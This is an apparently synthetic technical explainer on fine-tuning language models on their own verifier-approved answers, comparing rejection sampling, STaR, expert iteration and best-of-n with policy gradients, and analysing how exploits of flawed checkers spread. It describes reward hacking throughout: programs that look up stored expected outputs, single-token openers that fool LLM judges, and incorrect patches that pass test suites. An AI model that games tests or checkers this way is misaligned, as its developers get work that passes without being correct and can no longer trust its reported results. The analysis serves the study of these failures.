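# Fine-tuning a model on its own approved answers when the checker is flawed

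## How a model learns from its own approved answers

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. Its answers to the same question therefore vary, and some are right while others are wrong. Developers use this variation for training. They sample many answers to each question, discard those that an automatic checker rejects, and train the model to imitate the rest. The model then produces answers like the approved ones more often, without anyone having to write solutions by hand.

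The checker, or verifier, can be an answer key, a set of unit tests that run a program on chosen inputs, a proof checker, a reward model (a neural network that scores answers, usually after training on human preferences) or a second language model acting as judge. In practice, all of these approve some wrong answers. Even a proof checker certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement it is given, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, their survey of 58 studies. That statement may not capture the intended problem. A model that trains on its approved answers therefore trains on some of its own mistakes, and may learn to make mistakes that the checker approves.

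Policy-gradient reinforcement learning, the other main way to train against a verifier, carries the same risk. There it is usually called reward hacking, where the model receives reward, or increasing reward, without doing the intended task. Whether imitation is safer depends a good deal on how each method works.

### One round of selection

In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters write 100 solutions to each training question in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The model had already been fine-tuned on worked solutions. The verifier removed every solution whose final number differed from the answer key or whose arithmetic failed when Python recomputed it. About 53 solutions per question remained, but most repeated one another, so Yuan and colleagues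 kept one for each distinct list of equations, which left about five.

Next came supervised fine-tuning, the same procedure developers use on text that people wrote. It adjusts the model's weights θ to raise

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in K}\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where K is the kept set (here together with the original worked solutions), x is a question, y is a solution to it, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives that solution. Every kept solution counts equally. Rejected solutions do not appear in the sum at all. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh copy of the pretrained model on this data, and accuracy on the test questions came out at 41.7%, against 35.9% without the sampled solutions. A second round would sample from the new model and start again.

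The answers that pass the filter reflect what the model could already do. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, drew 192 samples for each of 100 counting problems from a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. About a third of the problems were hard for that model, but only 595 of the 7,961 kept samples came from them, and five of the 100 problems contributed none. Similarly, a flawed checker can approve a wrong answer only if the model produces it.

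### Best-of-n, rejection sampling, STaR and expert iteration

Best-of-n on its own involves no training. The model draws n answers and the system returns the one with the highest verifier score. In an early example, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a web-browsing model wrote 4, 16 or 64 answers to a question and a reward model picked one. With 64 answers, people preferred the pick to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. This method takes extra computation at every use. Best-of-n filtering turns the picks into training data, so that a fine-tuned model can give such an answer at the first attempt. The filter keeps the highest-scoring answer to each prompt even when all n are bad, whereas a yes-or-no verifier would reject them all.

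Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) is the single round described in the previous section. Yuan and colleagues named it but took the sampling step from earlier work.

The Self-Taught Reasoner, or *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), repeats the round and applies it to written reasoning. It starts with a pretrained model, a large set of questions with answers but no worked solutions, and a prompt with about ten worked examples. In each round, the model writes a rationale and an answer for every question, and rationales that end in the right answer go into the training set. Where the model got the answer wrong, it tries again with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. Zelikman and colleagues call this step rationalization. If the new rationale reaches that answer, it joins the training set with the hint deleted, as though the model had got there unaided. Fine-tuning restarts from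 the original pretrained model each round to avoid overfitting, and the fine-tuned model writes the next round's rationales, until accuracy levels off.

STaR uses rationalization because a model that trains only on its successes gets no signal from the questions it fails, so the plain loop eventually stalls. STaR checks only that a rationale's final answer matches the key and never checks the reasoning. With the hint in the prompt, a matching answer is easy to produce.

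STaR descends from expert iteration, a method that Anthony, Tian and Barber developed for the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). A fast neural network, the apprentice, learns to imitate the moves of a slow tree search, the expert. The improved apprentice then guides the search, which improves the expert. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022), Polu, Han and colleagues applied the method to a language model that writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which software checks every step. In each round, they searched for proofs of about 25,000 library theorems, added the successful proofs to a growing pool and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model on the pool. Over eight rounds, the share of held-out theorems that the model proved in one attempt rose from 56.3% to 62.6%.

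For language models, expert iteration has come to mean any repeated cycle of sampling, selection and fine-tuning in which each round samples from the latest model. In the earlier work on Hex, the tree search improved along with its apprentice, but an answer key or a test suite stays the same, so any flaw in it persists through every round.

### What policy gradients add

Policy-gradient methods do without a kept set. The "policy" is the model itself, viewed as a rule for choosing outputs. REINFORCE, the plainest member of the family, samples answers from the current model and moves the weights along

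$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

where J is the expected reward and r(x, y) the reward for answer y. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) splits the product in two: the gradient term is the direction in weight space that makes the answer likelier, and the number in front of it measures how good the answer was. A large reward gives a large push.

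If the reward is 1 for an approved answer and 0 for a rejected one, the rejected samples drop out of the REINFORCE gradient, leaving the fine-tuning gradient on the approved samples. Zelikman and colleagues make this point about STaR, which they say approximates a policy gradient method while taking many steps on each batch of data. Fine-tuning on approved answers and REINFORCE therefore begin with nearly the same update. If one exploits a verifier more than the other, the cause must be either what happens after the first step or what practical algorithms add to REINFORCE.

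Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, adds a comparison within groups. It draws G answers to the same question and replaces the reward of answer i with its advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the verifier approves one answer out of eight. That answer has an advantage of about +2.65, and each of the others has about −0.38. If it approves six of the eight, each approved answer gets about +0.58 and each rejected answer about −1.73. Approval therefore has the most effect when it is rare, and training makes rejected answers less likely rather than just leaving them out. An exploit gets the same +2.65 if it is the only approved answer in its group. If the verifier approves or rejects all eight, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to that step. Proximal Policy Optimization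 (PPO), an older related algorithm, gets its baseline from a second network that predicts reward. Both algorithms limit the size of each update, and both often include a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

Selection discards the failures that GRPO learns from. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) criticizes it for losing information about how the model's reasoning fails. Sampling new answers at every step does not by itself make up for this loss. The online version of RFT in *DeepSeekMath* samples this way, but it still applies no penalty to wrong answers and reinforces all approved ones equally.

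The methods also differ in how often they resample. In Chaudhry's experiment, iterated RFT drew its samples in three rounds, while GRPO drew from an updated model 300 times. Frequent resampling reinforces exploits because when an update makes the model slightly more likely to produce them, the next batch contains more of them, and they earn reward again.

### The mistakes a verifier makes

A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier approves, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 40 are right and approved, 10 are wrong and approved, and 50 are wrong and rejected. The acceptance rate is 50%. Exploits are false positives of a kind that the model can learn to produce, on purpose or by habit. If all ten false positives are exploits, the exploit share (their fraction of the approved answers) is 20%. The average proxy reward,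 which is the verifier's score, is 0.5. The average true reward, which is the score a perfect judge would give, is 0.4.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) use the same two fractions under other names in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check determines the reward. The paper notes that the training objective depends only on the acceptance rate, so replacing ten right answers with ten exploits leaves it unchanged. It also proves that a complete record of training, with every prompt, sample, verdict and gradient, has the same distribution whether or not some approved answers are wrong. A monitor therefore cannot detect exploits from that record without outside information about correctness. The proof concerns reinforcement learning, but a selection filter uses the same verdicts and has no extra information about correctness.

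How much harm a checker's error does depends heavily on its kind. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong, and not on anything else about the question or answer. For example, a verifier that flips 20% of its verdicts at random has a constant false-positive rate during training, because no style of wrong answer passes more often than another. A systematic error depends on the content of the question and answer. The model can learn to trigger or avoid it, so the error rate can change a great deal during training.

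A model can't exploit every systematic error in its checker. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines false positives that come with an existing suite of code tests and recur on the same tasks. Gupta and Joshi count a systematic false positive as exploitable only if the model can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

The sum 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 equals 79.637, but one of the verifiers that Egashira and colleagues built also accepts answers whose relative error is small enough. An answer like 79.6 could pass, so a model can earn reward by estimating instead of calculating. A checker that compares strings may also produce false negatives, such as rejecting 0.5 because the answer key has 1/2.

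Tests can approve incorrect code when they omit the inputs on which it fails. Suppose the task is to sort a list, and no test includes a repeated number. A program that sorts correctly but drops duplicates passes every test. That could be an honest mistake, but a program that stores the expected outputs and looks them up is an exploit, and the same method works on any task whose tests the model can read or guess. Incorrect programs can often pass real test suites too. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, in which an automated attacker found a known-incorrect patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks.

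Judging models can approve responses that contain no answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, the reference answer and a response with no content. On one set of mixed-subject questions, the open model Qwen2.5-72B approved a response of only "Thought process:" 67% of the time and a single colon 49% of the time. They discovered the flaw when a training run collapsed because the model being trained had learned to write such openers and stop.

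### What "exploits less" could mean

There are arguments for and against expecting a model that imitates its approved answers to exploit the verifier less than a model trained by policy gradient. With few rounds of selection, a rare exploit has little opportunity to spread. But selection never penalizes an answer, and it gives a kept exploit as much weight as a kept solution. A comparison of the two methods also has to hold something equal, and there are at least three options for what that should be.

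An engineer with a fixed amount of computing would compare the methods using the same number of samples. Chaudhry did this on the 100 counting problems, with 19,200 samples for each method and a verifier that compared exact integers. GRPO raised test accuracy from 67.3% to 78.8%, while RFT reached only 69.6% despite more careful tuning. With a flawed verifier, RFT might therefore show fewer exploits than GRPO for the same number of samples simply because it has learned less overall.

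Comparing models at equal KL divergence is meant to correct for that, since the models have then moved equally far from their starting point. KL divergence is the average, over the trained model's answers, of log(π_θ(y | x) / π_0(y | x)), where π_0 is the starting model, and is measured in nats. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured best-of-n and PPO on this scale and found that PPO uses far more KL, both in improving the true score and in degrading it. The KL of best-of-n stays small. The usual formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives about 6 nats even for n = 1,000. They concluded that KL should not be used to compare different methods. A model can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL without changing the true or the proxy score, and a tiny, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially. When they plotted true score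 against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

The third candidate is true performance, which means stopping each method when it reaches the same true reward and then counting the exploits. This comes closest to what a developer would want to know: how much exploitation accompanies a given level of real skill. But it requires a trusted measure of true reward, which developers who rely on a flawed verifier usually lack. One of the methods may also never reach the chosen level.

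The ranking can change depending on which of these bases is used. Suppose that after 20,000 samples RFT solves 50% of tasks and exploits the verifier on 4%, while GRPO solves 70% and exploits it on 10%. RFT then exploits less at equal sampling budget. But if GRPO was exploiting the verifier on only 2% of tasks when it passed the 50% mark, a third of the way through its run, then GRPO exploits less at equal true performance. At equal KL, either method could exploit less, depending on how far each model had moved by the time it solved 50% of tasks.

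## Theory of a single round of selection

Researchers on online AI safety forums disagree about whether imitation is a safer way to train a model than reinforcement learning. The basic argument for imitation is that an imitator won't deliberately do what its demonstrator would not do, whereas a model that learns from reward may find creative and harmful ways to earn it. A related argument is that training on a fixed set of samples leaves less room for exploration. When a long task is judged only at the end, the model is free to seek approval in different ways, and an optimizer that keeps collecting fresh samples can try many of them. Applied to a model that learns from its own approved answers, the argument is that selection only picks among things the model already does.

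Critics reply that a lot of reward hacking would remain without reinforcement learning, and that expert iteration is one source of it. They also ask why a model trained to imitate a second model would be any safer if that second model was trained by reinforcement learning. The same question applies to fine-tuning a model on its own approved answers, because the demonstrator is the model combined with a flawed verifier, and that combination does produce exploits. A further objection is that useful behaviour requires some selection pressure, so a developer who avoids reinforcement learning may need a more capable model to reach the same usefulness.

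For one round of selection, it's possible to work out how much of each side's case holds.

### Conditioning on approval

Let π_0(y | x) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y to question x, and let a(x) be the acceptance rate on that question. If the model samples freely and the verifier discards what it rejects, the surviving answers follow the distribution

$$q(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}\pi_0(y\mid x)/a(x) & \text{if the verifier approves } y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

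The distribution of approved answers, q, is the starting model's distribution conditioned on approval. Fine-tuning on these answers raises their average log-probability. With unlimited samples and a model flexible enough to represent any distribution, that average is highest when the model's distribution equals q.

The formula implies that no answer can become more than 1/a(x) times as likely as it was, and that any two approved answers keep the same relative probability, whether they are right or wrong.

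Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, produces an exploit 1% of the time, and gives an answer that the verifier rejects the other 79% of the time. The verifier accepts 21% of answers, so if the model learns to imitate the accepted answers perfectly, each becomes 1/0.21, or about 4.8, times as likely. The model then answers correctly 95.2% of the time and produces exploits 4.8% of the time. Exploits are almost five times as common as before, which supports the critics, but there is still one exploit for every 20 correct answers, and the model is far more accurate. The verifier approves all the remaining errors, so the average proxy reward is 1.0 while the average true reward is 0.952, and filtering again with the same verifier would remove nothing.

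The cap is much less reassuring on hard problems. If a model never solves a problem but produces an exploit once in 1,000 attempts, the acceptance rate is 0.1% and the cap is 1,000. A model that perfectly imitates the accepted answers will then exploit the verifier every time.

### The same calculation for policy gradients

A policy-gradient method with no KL penalty aims only for high average reward. With a yes-or-no verifier, any model whose answers all pass has reached the maximum, including one that gives the same exploit every time. Conditioning picks out one particular model from this large set. For any distribution p that gives only approved answers,

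$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_0)=\log\frac{1}{a}+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The second term is zero only when p equals q, so conditioning is the smallest change, measured by KL divergence, that makes every answer pass. In the example, this change is log(1/0.21), or 1.56 nats. A model that produced only exploits would be at least 4.6 nats from the starting model.

Adding a KL penalty brings the two methods much closer together. The penalized objective is average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. Its optimum, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, take from earlier work, is

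$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

When the reward is 1 or 0, the probability of every approved answer rises by the same factor, which is always below 1/a. With β = 0.5, the example model would give 63.1% correct answers, 3.2% exploits and 33.7% rejected answers, which is again one exploit for every 20 correct answers. As β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the conditioned distribution.

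So with a yes-or-no verifier, a penalized policy gradient that reached its optimum would exploit the verifier no more than a perfect round of selection would. At equal true performance on a given question, both would exploit the verifier at the same rate. Any difference must come from something this calculation leaves out, such as a missing penalty, a run that stops short of the optimum, or how a network generalizes from limited data.

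Limited data especially affects rare exploits. An exploit with a probability of 0.01% has about a 1% chance of appearing among 100 samples for one question, so it would appear about ten times over 1,000 such questions. Averaged over many repetitions of the sampling, its share of the kept answers matches what conditioning predicts. But a network uses the same weights for every question, so training on ten programs that look up the expected outputs might lead it to write such programs for questions where none were sampled. The cap is proved only for a perfect imitator, and the proof doesn't rule out a real network exceeding it.

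### Best-of-n and its n-fold cap

Best-of-n has a similar cap. It can return an answer y only if y is among the n draws. Each draw produces y with probability π_0(y | x), so the chance that at least one does is at most n π_0(y | x). This bound holds for any verifier scores, and it also applies to the total probability of a set of answers, such as all the exploits on a question. If an exploit starts with a probability of one in a million and n is 1,000, best-of-n returns it with a probability of at most one in 1,000.

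Beirami and colleagues derive the exact probability for the case where no two answers have the same score. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of n draws scores no higher than y only if all n of them do, which has probability F(y)ⁿ. Subtracting the chance that all n score lower leaves

$$\pi^{(n)}(y\mid x)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n$$

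Since F(y) − F⁻(y) = π_0(y | x), the right-hand side factors into π_0(y | x) times a sum of n terms. Each term is at most 1, which again gives the n-fold cap. An answer gets close to its cap only if it scores near the top and is rare enough that the model rarely draws it twice.

A verifier that gives graded scores can rank exploits above correct answers, which a yes-or-no verifier can't do when it approves both. Suppose the model again produces 20% correct answers and 1% exploits, and a reward model ranks all exploits first, then all correct answers, then everything else. The table compares this reward model with a yes-or-no verifier that approves both exploits and correct answers, with ties broken at random.

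| n | Upper bound on KL (nats) | Correct, graded scores | Exploits, graded scores | Exploits, yes-or-no verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.64 | 57.1% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 82.8% | 14.9% | 4.7% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 52.6% | 47.4% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% | 4.8% |

With graded scores, accuracy peaks at about 83% near n = 14 and then falls as exploits displace correct answers. Gao and colleagues also measured this rise and fall with learned reward models. With a yes-or-no verdict, the share of exploits levels off at the 4.8% given by conditioning, however large n becomes. Selecting from the model's own answers therefore has a mild effect when the verifier scores exploits and correct answers equally. If it scores exploits higher, enough sampling can raise them from 1% of answers to nearly all of the output. With unlimited sampling, best-of-n always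 returns the highest-scoring answer the model can produce, and maximizing reward without a penalty leads to the same result.

### The KL divergence of best-of-n

The KL figures in the table come from the usual formula, log n − (n − 1)/n. To derive it, rank all possible answers by score and let u be the fraction that a given answer beats, weighted by probability. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its density is n uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the factor by which selection has raised the probability of answers at that rank. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that factor:

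$$\log n+(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

because the average of log u for the best of n draws is −1/n.

The derivation treats the answers as a continuum, so that no single answer has appreciable probability. Many papers nevertheless used the formula as an exact equality for language models. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, where the verifier scores the second higher. Best-of-n returns the second with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. The true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.91 nats for n = 1,000.

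The formula's error depends on how often the model gives the same answer more than once. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula overestimates the KL by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 16 and no answer likelier than one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats, so the formula should work well for long answers. It can fail badly for short answers, or on questions where the top-scoring answer is already common. In those cases, a comparison at equal KL that relies on the formula overstates the change made by best-of-n and so understates its reward per nat.

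The returns to a larger n also shrink quickly. Beirami and colleagues show that the verifier scores the pick above a fresh answer from the starting model at most n/(n + 1) of the time. The n draws and the fresh answer are n + 1 samples from the same distribution, so if there are no ties, each is equally likely to score highest. The limit is 80% for n = 4 and 94% for n = 16. Most of the gain in proxy reward comes at small n, where the cap on exploits is still tight.

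The caps multiply when selection happens in stages. A blockwise version of best-of-n draws n candidates for the next stretch of text, keeps the best one, and continues from there. Each stage can raise the probability of its stretch up to n-fold. Choosing among four candidates at each of ten stages can therefore raise the probability of the full answer by a factor of up to 4¹⁰, or about a million, compared with at most four when choosing among four complete answers.

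### Which prompts fill the kept set

The calculations so far have covered one question at a time. A training set contains many questions, and the developer decides how much each one contributes. Suppose half the prompts are easy for the model, with 50% correct answers, and half are hard, with 0.1% correct answers. In each half, 1% of the answers are exploits.

Out of 1,000 samples from each half, the easy prompts yield 500 correct answers and 10 exploits, while the hard prompts yield one correct answer and 10 exploits. If the developer keeps every approved sample, 20 of the 521 are exploits, or about 3.8%. With the same answers and the same verifier, the developer could instead keep one approved sample per prompt, chosen at random, so that easy problems do not dominate the data. About 2% of the samples kept from easy prompts would then be exploits, compared with 10 in 11, or 91%, of those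 kept from hard prompts. The combined set would be about 46% exploits.

The 46% figure applies when each prompt is sampled enough times to get an approved answer. With 10 samples per prompt, only about a tenth of the hard prompts have one, and exploits make up about 10% of the kept set. With 100 samples, two thirds of the hard prompts have one, and the share of exploits rises to about 38%. Drawing more samples to cover difficult problems therefore makes this training set worse.

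Keeping every sample is less safe than its 3.8% suggests. A perfect imitator learns the right distribution for each prompt separately, no matter how many examples each prompt contributes, so under either rule it would exploit the verifier on 91% of its attempts at hard prompts and 46% of attempts overall. The mix of prompts in the training data matters because real networks are not perfect imitators. When hard prompts supply only 2% of the data, the network mostly learns to solve easy problems, and it may apply that approach to the hard ones. When they supply half, close to half of all the examples demonstrate how to exploit the verifier. I expect a real model to fall somewhere between these extremes, but this calculation can't be used to work out where.

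Removing duplicates, as Yuan and colleagues did, shifts the balance in a similar way. They kept about five solutions per question. If one of these reached the right number by faulty reasoning that the model used only once, its share of that question's approved solutions would rise from about 1 in 53 to 1 in 5. Best-of-n filtering also gives every prompt equal weight, because it keeps one answer for each.

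GRPO gives an approved answer more weight when approval is rare within its group. With groups of eight answers, hard prompts in this example would supply about 6% of the total upward push in the first batch, compared with 2% of the data when a developer keeps every approved sample. Exploits would receive about 7% of the push, compared with 3.8% of the data when the developer keeps every approved sample and 46% when the developer keeps one per prompt. The choice of which approved samples to keep can therefore matter more than the choice between selection and policy gradients.

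### Quantilizers

Capping how much more likely any output can become is an old idea in AI safety. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a system that ranks possible actions by an imperfect proxy for what its designers want, then picks at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the best one. The fraction is a share of the probability that a trusted base distribution assigns to the actions. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer draws from the top-ranked tenth of what the base distribution would do, so no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under that distribution.

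This limits harm even when the designers know nothing about the proxy's errors. If c(y) is any cost that is never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c]\le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c]$$

The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the checker's errors. It is useful only if the base distribution is already safe, because a tenfold increase in expected harm may be tolerable if the harm starts small but may not be if it starts large.

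Perfect imitation of approved answers is a quantilizer whose q equals the acceptance rate. Best-of-n is similar, but it favours higher-ranked answers gradually instead of cutting off at a threshold, and it can raise an answer's probability by at most a factor of n. The designer of a quantilizer chooses q in advance, which caps this factor at 1/q, whereas a filter's acceptance rate depends on how hard the question is. On the hard prompts above, the acceptance rate is 1.1%, so an answer's probability can rise 91-fold. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would limit exploits to 10% of its output on those prompts, but 89% would be answers the verifier rejects and only 1% would be correct.

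### Why a small KL divergence is not enough

If selection raises no output's probability by more than a factor of C, the KL divergence from the starting model is at most log C. A small KL divergence does not guarantee such a cap, because it is an average and can be small even when a few outputs have become enormously more likely.

The danger is greatest when the verifier's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. The proxy reward is the true value plus this error. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, a model can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. If the true value is light-tailed, the average true value of such models approaches the starting model's average as the KL divergence approaches zero. This failure is called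 catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose the chance that an answer's score exceeds t is 1/t², so that scores above a million have a probability of 10⁻¹². Suppose also that the model is changed to give such an answer once in 1,000 attempts and otherwise behaves as before, so 99.9% of its samples would show nothing unusual. Its average score is now at least 1,000, yet its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.02 nats. The change makes those high-scoring answers a billion times as likely. Best-of-4 can have a KL divergence of 0.64 nats, over 30 times as large, but it can make them at most four times as likely.

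This result shows that such models exist, but training may not find them. A run with a KL penalty might instead raise the KL divergence and the true value together. When error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, the average true value of the optimal model grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Tests in the same work on two open reward models, with roughly 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, found no scores above 100, which is consistent with light tails. A verifier that can only answer yes or no has bounded scores, so it can't produce a heavy-tailed proxy reward. The harm from an answer may still be unbounded. A rare exploit that deletes a company's data does far more harm than one wrong answer, and a small KL divergence does not limit the expected harm from making it more common.

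Heavy-tailed errors can also make selection ineffective. Suppose a developer keeps only answers whose score exceeds a very high threshold, and the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of a light-tailed true value. Almost every answer that passes will pass because of a large error, so the kept answers will be about as good, on average, as unfiltered ones. The cap limits the damage selection can do, but it doesn't guarantee improvement.

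Both kinds of limit also depend on the starting model. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) study reinforcement learning with a KL penalty towards a base model that only predicts what a trusted agent would do, which is how they describe current language models. If the base model is a Bayesian predictor, it is uncertain about the trusted agent and so leaves some probability on actions the agent would never take. A penalty measured against the predictor therefore permits more than one measured against the agent would. As a theoretical alternative, Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the principle "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Filtering a model's own samples has the same weakness, because it caps an exploit's probability at a multiple of the probability the starting model already gives it, even if no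 human author of the training data would have written that exploit.

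## Theory of repeated rounds

For any one question, a perfect round of selection with a yes-or-no verifier does not change the share of approved answers that are exploits. Real training usually continues with samples from a model that earlier updates have changed, and the share can then rise or fall.

### The same first step

Suppose a developer pools all the approved samples from a batch of prompts and fine-tunes on them. At the model that produced the samples, the expected gradient is

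$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big|\,\text{approved}\big]=\frac{1}{a}\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where r is 1 for an approved answer and 0 otherwise, and a is the acceptance rate over the whole batch. The right-hand side is the REINFORCE gradient divided by a. The two first steps point the same way and differ only in length.

This holds for pooled samples. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that other ways of averaging amount to maximizing other functions of each prompt's acceptance rate a(x). REINFORCE maximizes a(x) itself. Averaging the approved samples within each prompt first, so that every prompt counts equally, comes close to maximizing log a(x), and GRPO comes close to maximizing 2 arcsin √a(x). Each prompt's weight is the slope of the function at that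 prompt's acceptance rate. A prompt with a 1% acceptance rate gets the same weight as one with a 50% rate under REINFORCE, about 5 times as much under GRPO, and 50 times as much under the logarithm.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to the plain average. A flexible enough model would maximize all of them by getting every answer approved. The choice matters more with a flawed verifier, because exploits are most likely to outnumber correct answers on hard prompts.

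### After the first step

Ordinary fine-tuning takes its next steps on the same samples. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) describes rejection-sampling fine-tuning as minimizing the KL divergence from the distribution of approved answers, q, to the model, using samples from the starting model throughout. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) relates this goal to the reinforcement-learning one through the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u. If u is the ratio of the new model's probability to the starting model's, then

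$$\text{acceptance rate of }\pi_\theta\;\ge\;a+a\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where a is now the starting model's acceptance rate on the question. Imitation raises the right-hand side, which is only a lower bound on what REINFORCE raises. Take the earlier example of a model that answers correctly 20% of the time and exploits the verifier 1% of the time. After perfect imitation its acceptance rate is 100%, but the bound is only 54%. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) cites Qin and Springenberg for the general point that the bound loosens as the model moves away from the one that supplied the samples.

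The looseness of the bound is an advantage when it comes to exploits. Only q maximizes the bound, so maximizing it determines the share of exploits, whereas maximizing the acceptance rate itself does not.

Expert iteration and REINFORCE are related methods that differ in how often they draw new samples from the model. *RL's Razor* (2025) proves that policy gradient with a 0/1 reward amounts to alternately filtering the current model's samples and moving the model towards those that remain. Expert iteration nearly completes this move before sampling again, whereas REINFORCE samples again after one gradient step.

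Negative updates create less of a difference between the methods than one might expect. The average of ∇ log π over a model's own samples is zero, so subtracting a baseline from every reward leaves the expected REINFORCE gradient unchanged. With fresh samples, penalizing rejected answers mostly reduces noise. With old samples, it can wreck the model, and *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) discusses dropping the negative examples as a simple remedy. Dropping them keeps the model closer to the one that produced the samples, which limits its progress before it has to sample again. Neither method applies a negative update to an exploit itself, because the verifier approved it.

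### Perfect imitation keeps the share fixed

With a yes-or-no verifier, a model that perfectly imitates its approved answers makes all its progress on a question in the first round, because every answer it gives after that passes the filter. The example model stays at 4.8% exploits no matter how many more rounds the developer runs.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In their model, people pick one of K generated images, favoring those with higher reward, and the developer retrains only on the picks. If the generator can represent any distribution and gives the top-reward images some probability at the start, repeated retraining converges to the starting distribution restricted to those images. If the reward is only yes or no, the model converges to producing only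 approved answers, in their original proportions. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) reaches the same limit when it ignores fluctuations in individual preferences.

The share of exploits in the pooled training data can still jump, even though no single prompt's share changes. In the earlier half-easy, half-hard set of prompts, exploits made up 3.8% of the data when the developer kept every approved sample. If the model imitates that data perfectly, all its answers pass in round two, so hard prompts supply half of the new data and exploits make up 46% of it. A developer who inspected only the first round's data would have found few exploits.

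With small samples, the outcome depends partly on chance. If the developer keeps one approved answer per question and the model copies it exactly, the model repeats that answer in every later round, and in the running example there's a 4.8% chance that it is an exploit. STaR departs further from the formula because Zelikman and colleagues decode greedily, taking the most likely token at each step, instead of sampling. An exploit that the model would sample 1% of the time would then rarely enter the training set, while one that was the model's default answer to a question would enter it every time.

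### Exact policy gradient favours the majority

Moya and colleagues work through the simplest policy-gradient case, with one prompt and three possible answers: one correct, one exploiting and one that the verifier rejects. Each answer has its own adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. If the model follows the exact gradient of the acceptance rate in continuous time, then

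$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_e}{p_c}=(1-a)(p_e-p_c)$$

where p_e and p_c are the probabilities of the exploit and the correct answer. The exploit share grows only if the exploit is already the likelier of the two, that is, only if its share exceeds one half. Otherwise it shrinks.

The gradient raises an answer's score in proportion to how often the model gives that answer, so common approved answers become more common relative to rare ones. Imitation starts out with the same bias, but if the developer keeps fitting the same samples, the model comes to give the rare answers as often as they appear in those samples. If the developer resamples early, the next round trains on the answers of a partly trained model, which still favors the common ones too much.

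Solving the equations up to the point where the verifier approves 99% of answers gives these exploit shares:

| Correct and exploiting answers at the start | Share under perfect imitation | Share under exact policy gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% and 1% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 20% and 1% | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% and 1% | 90.9% | 99.9% |

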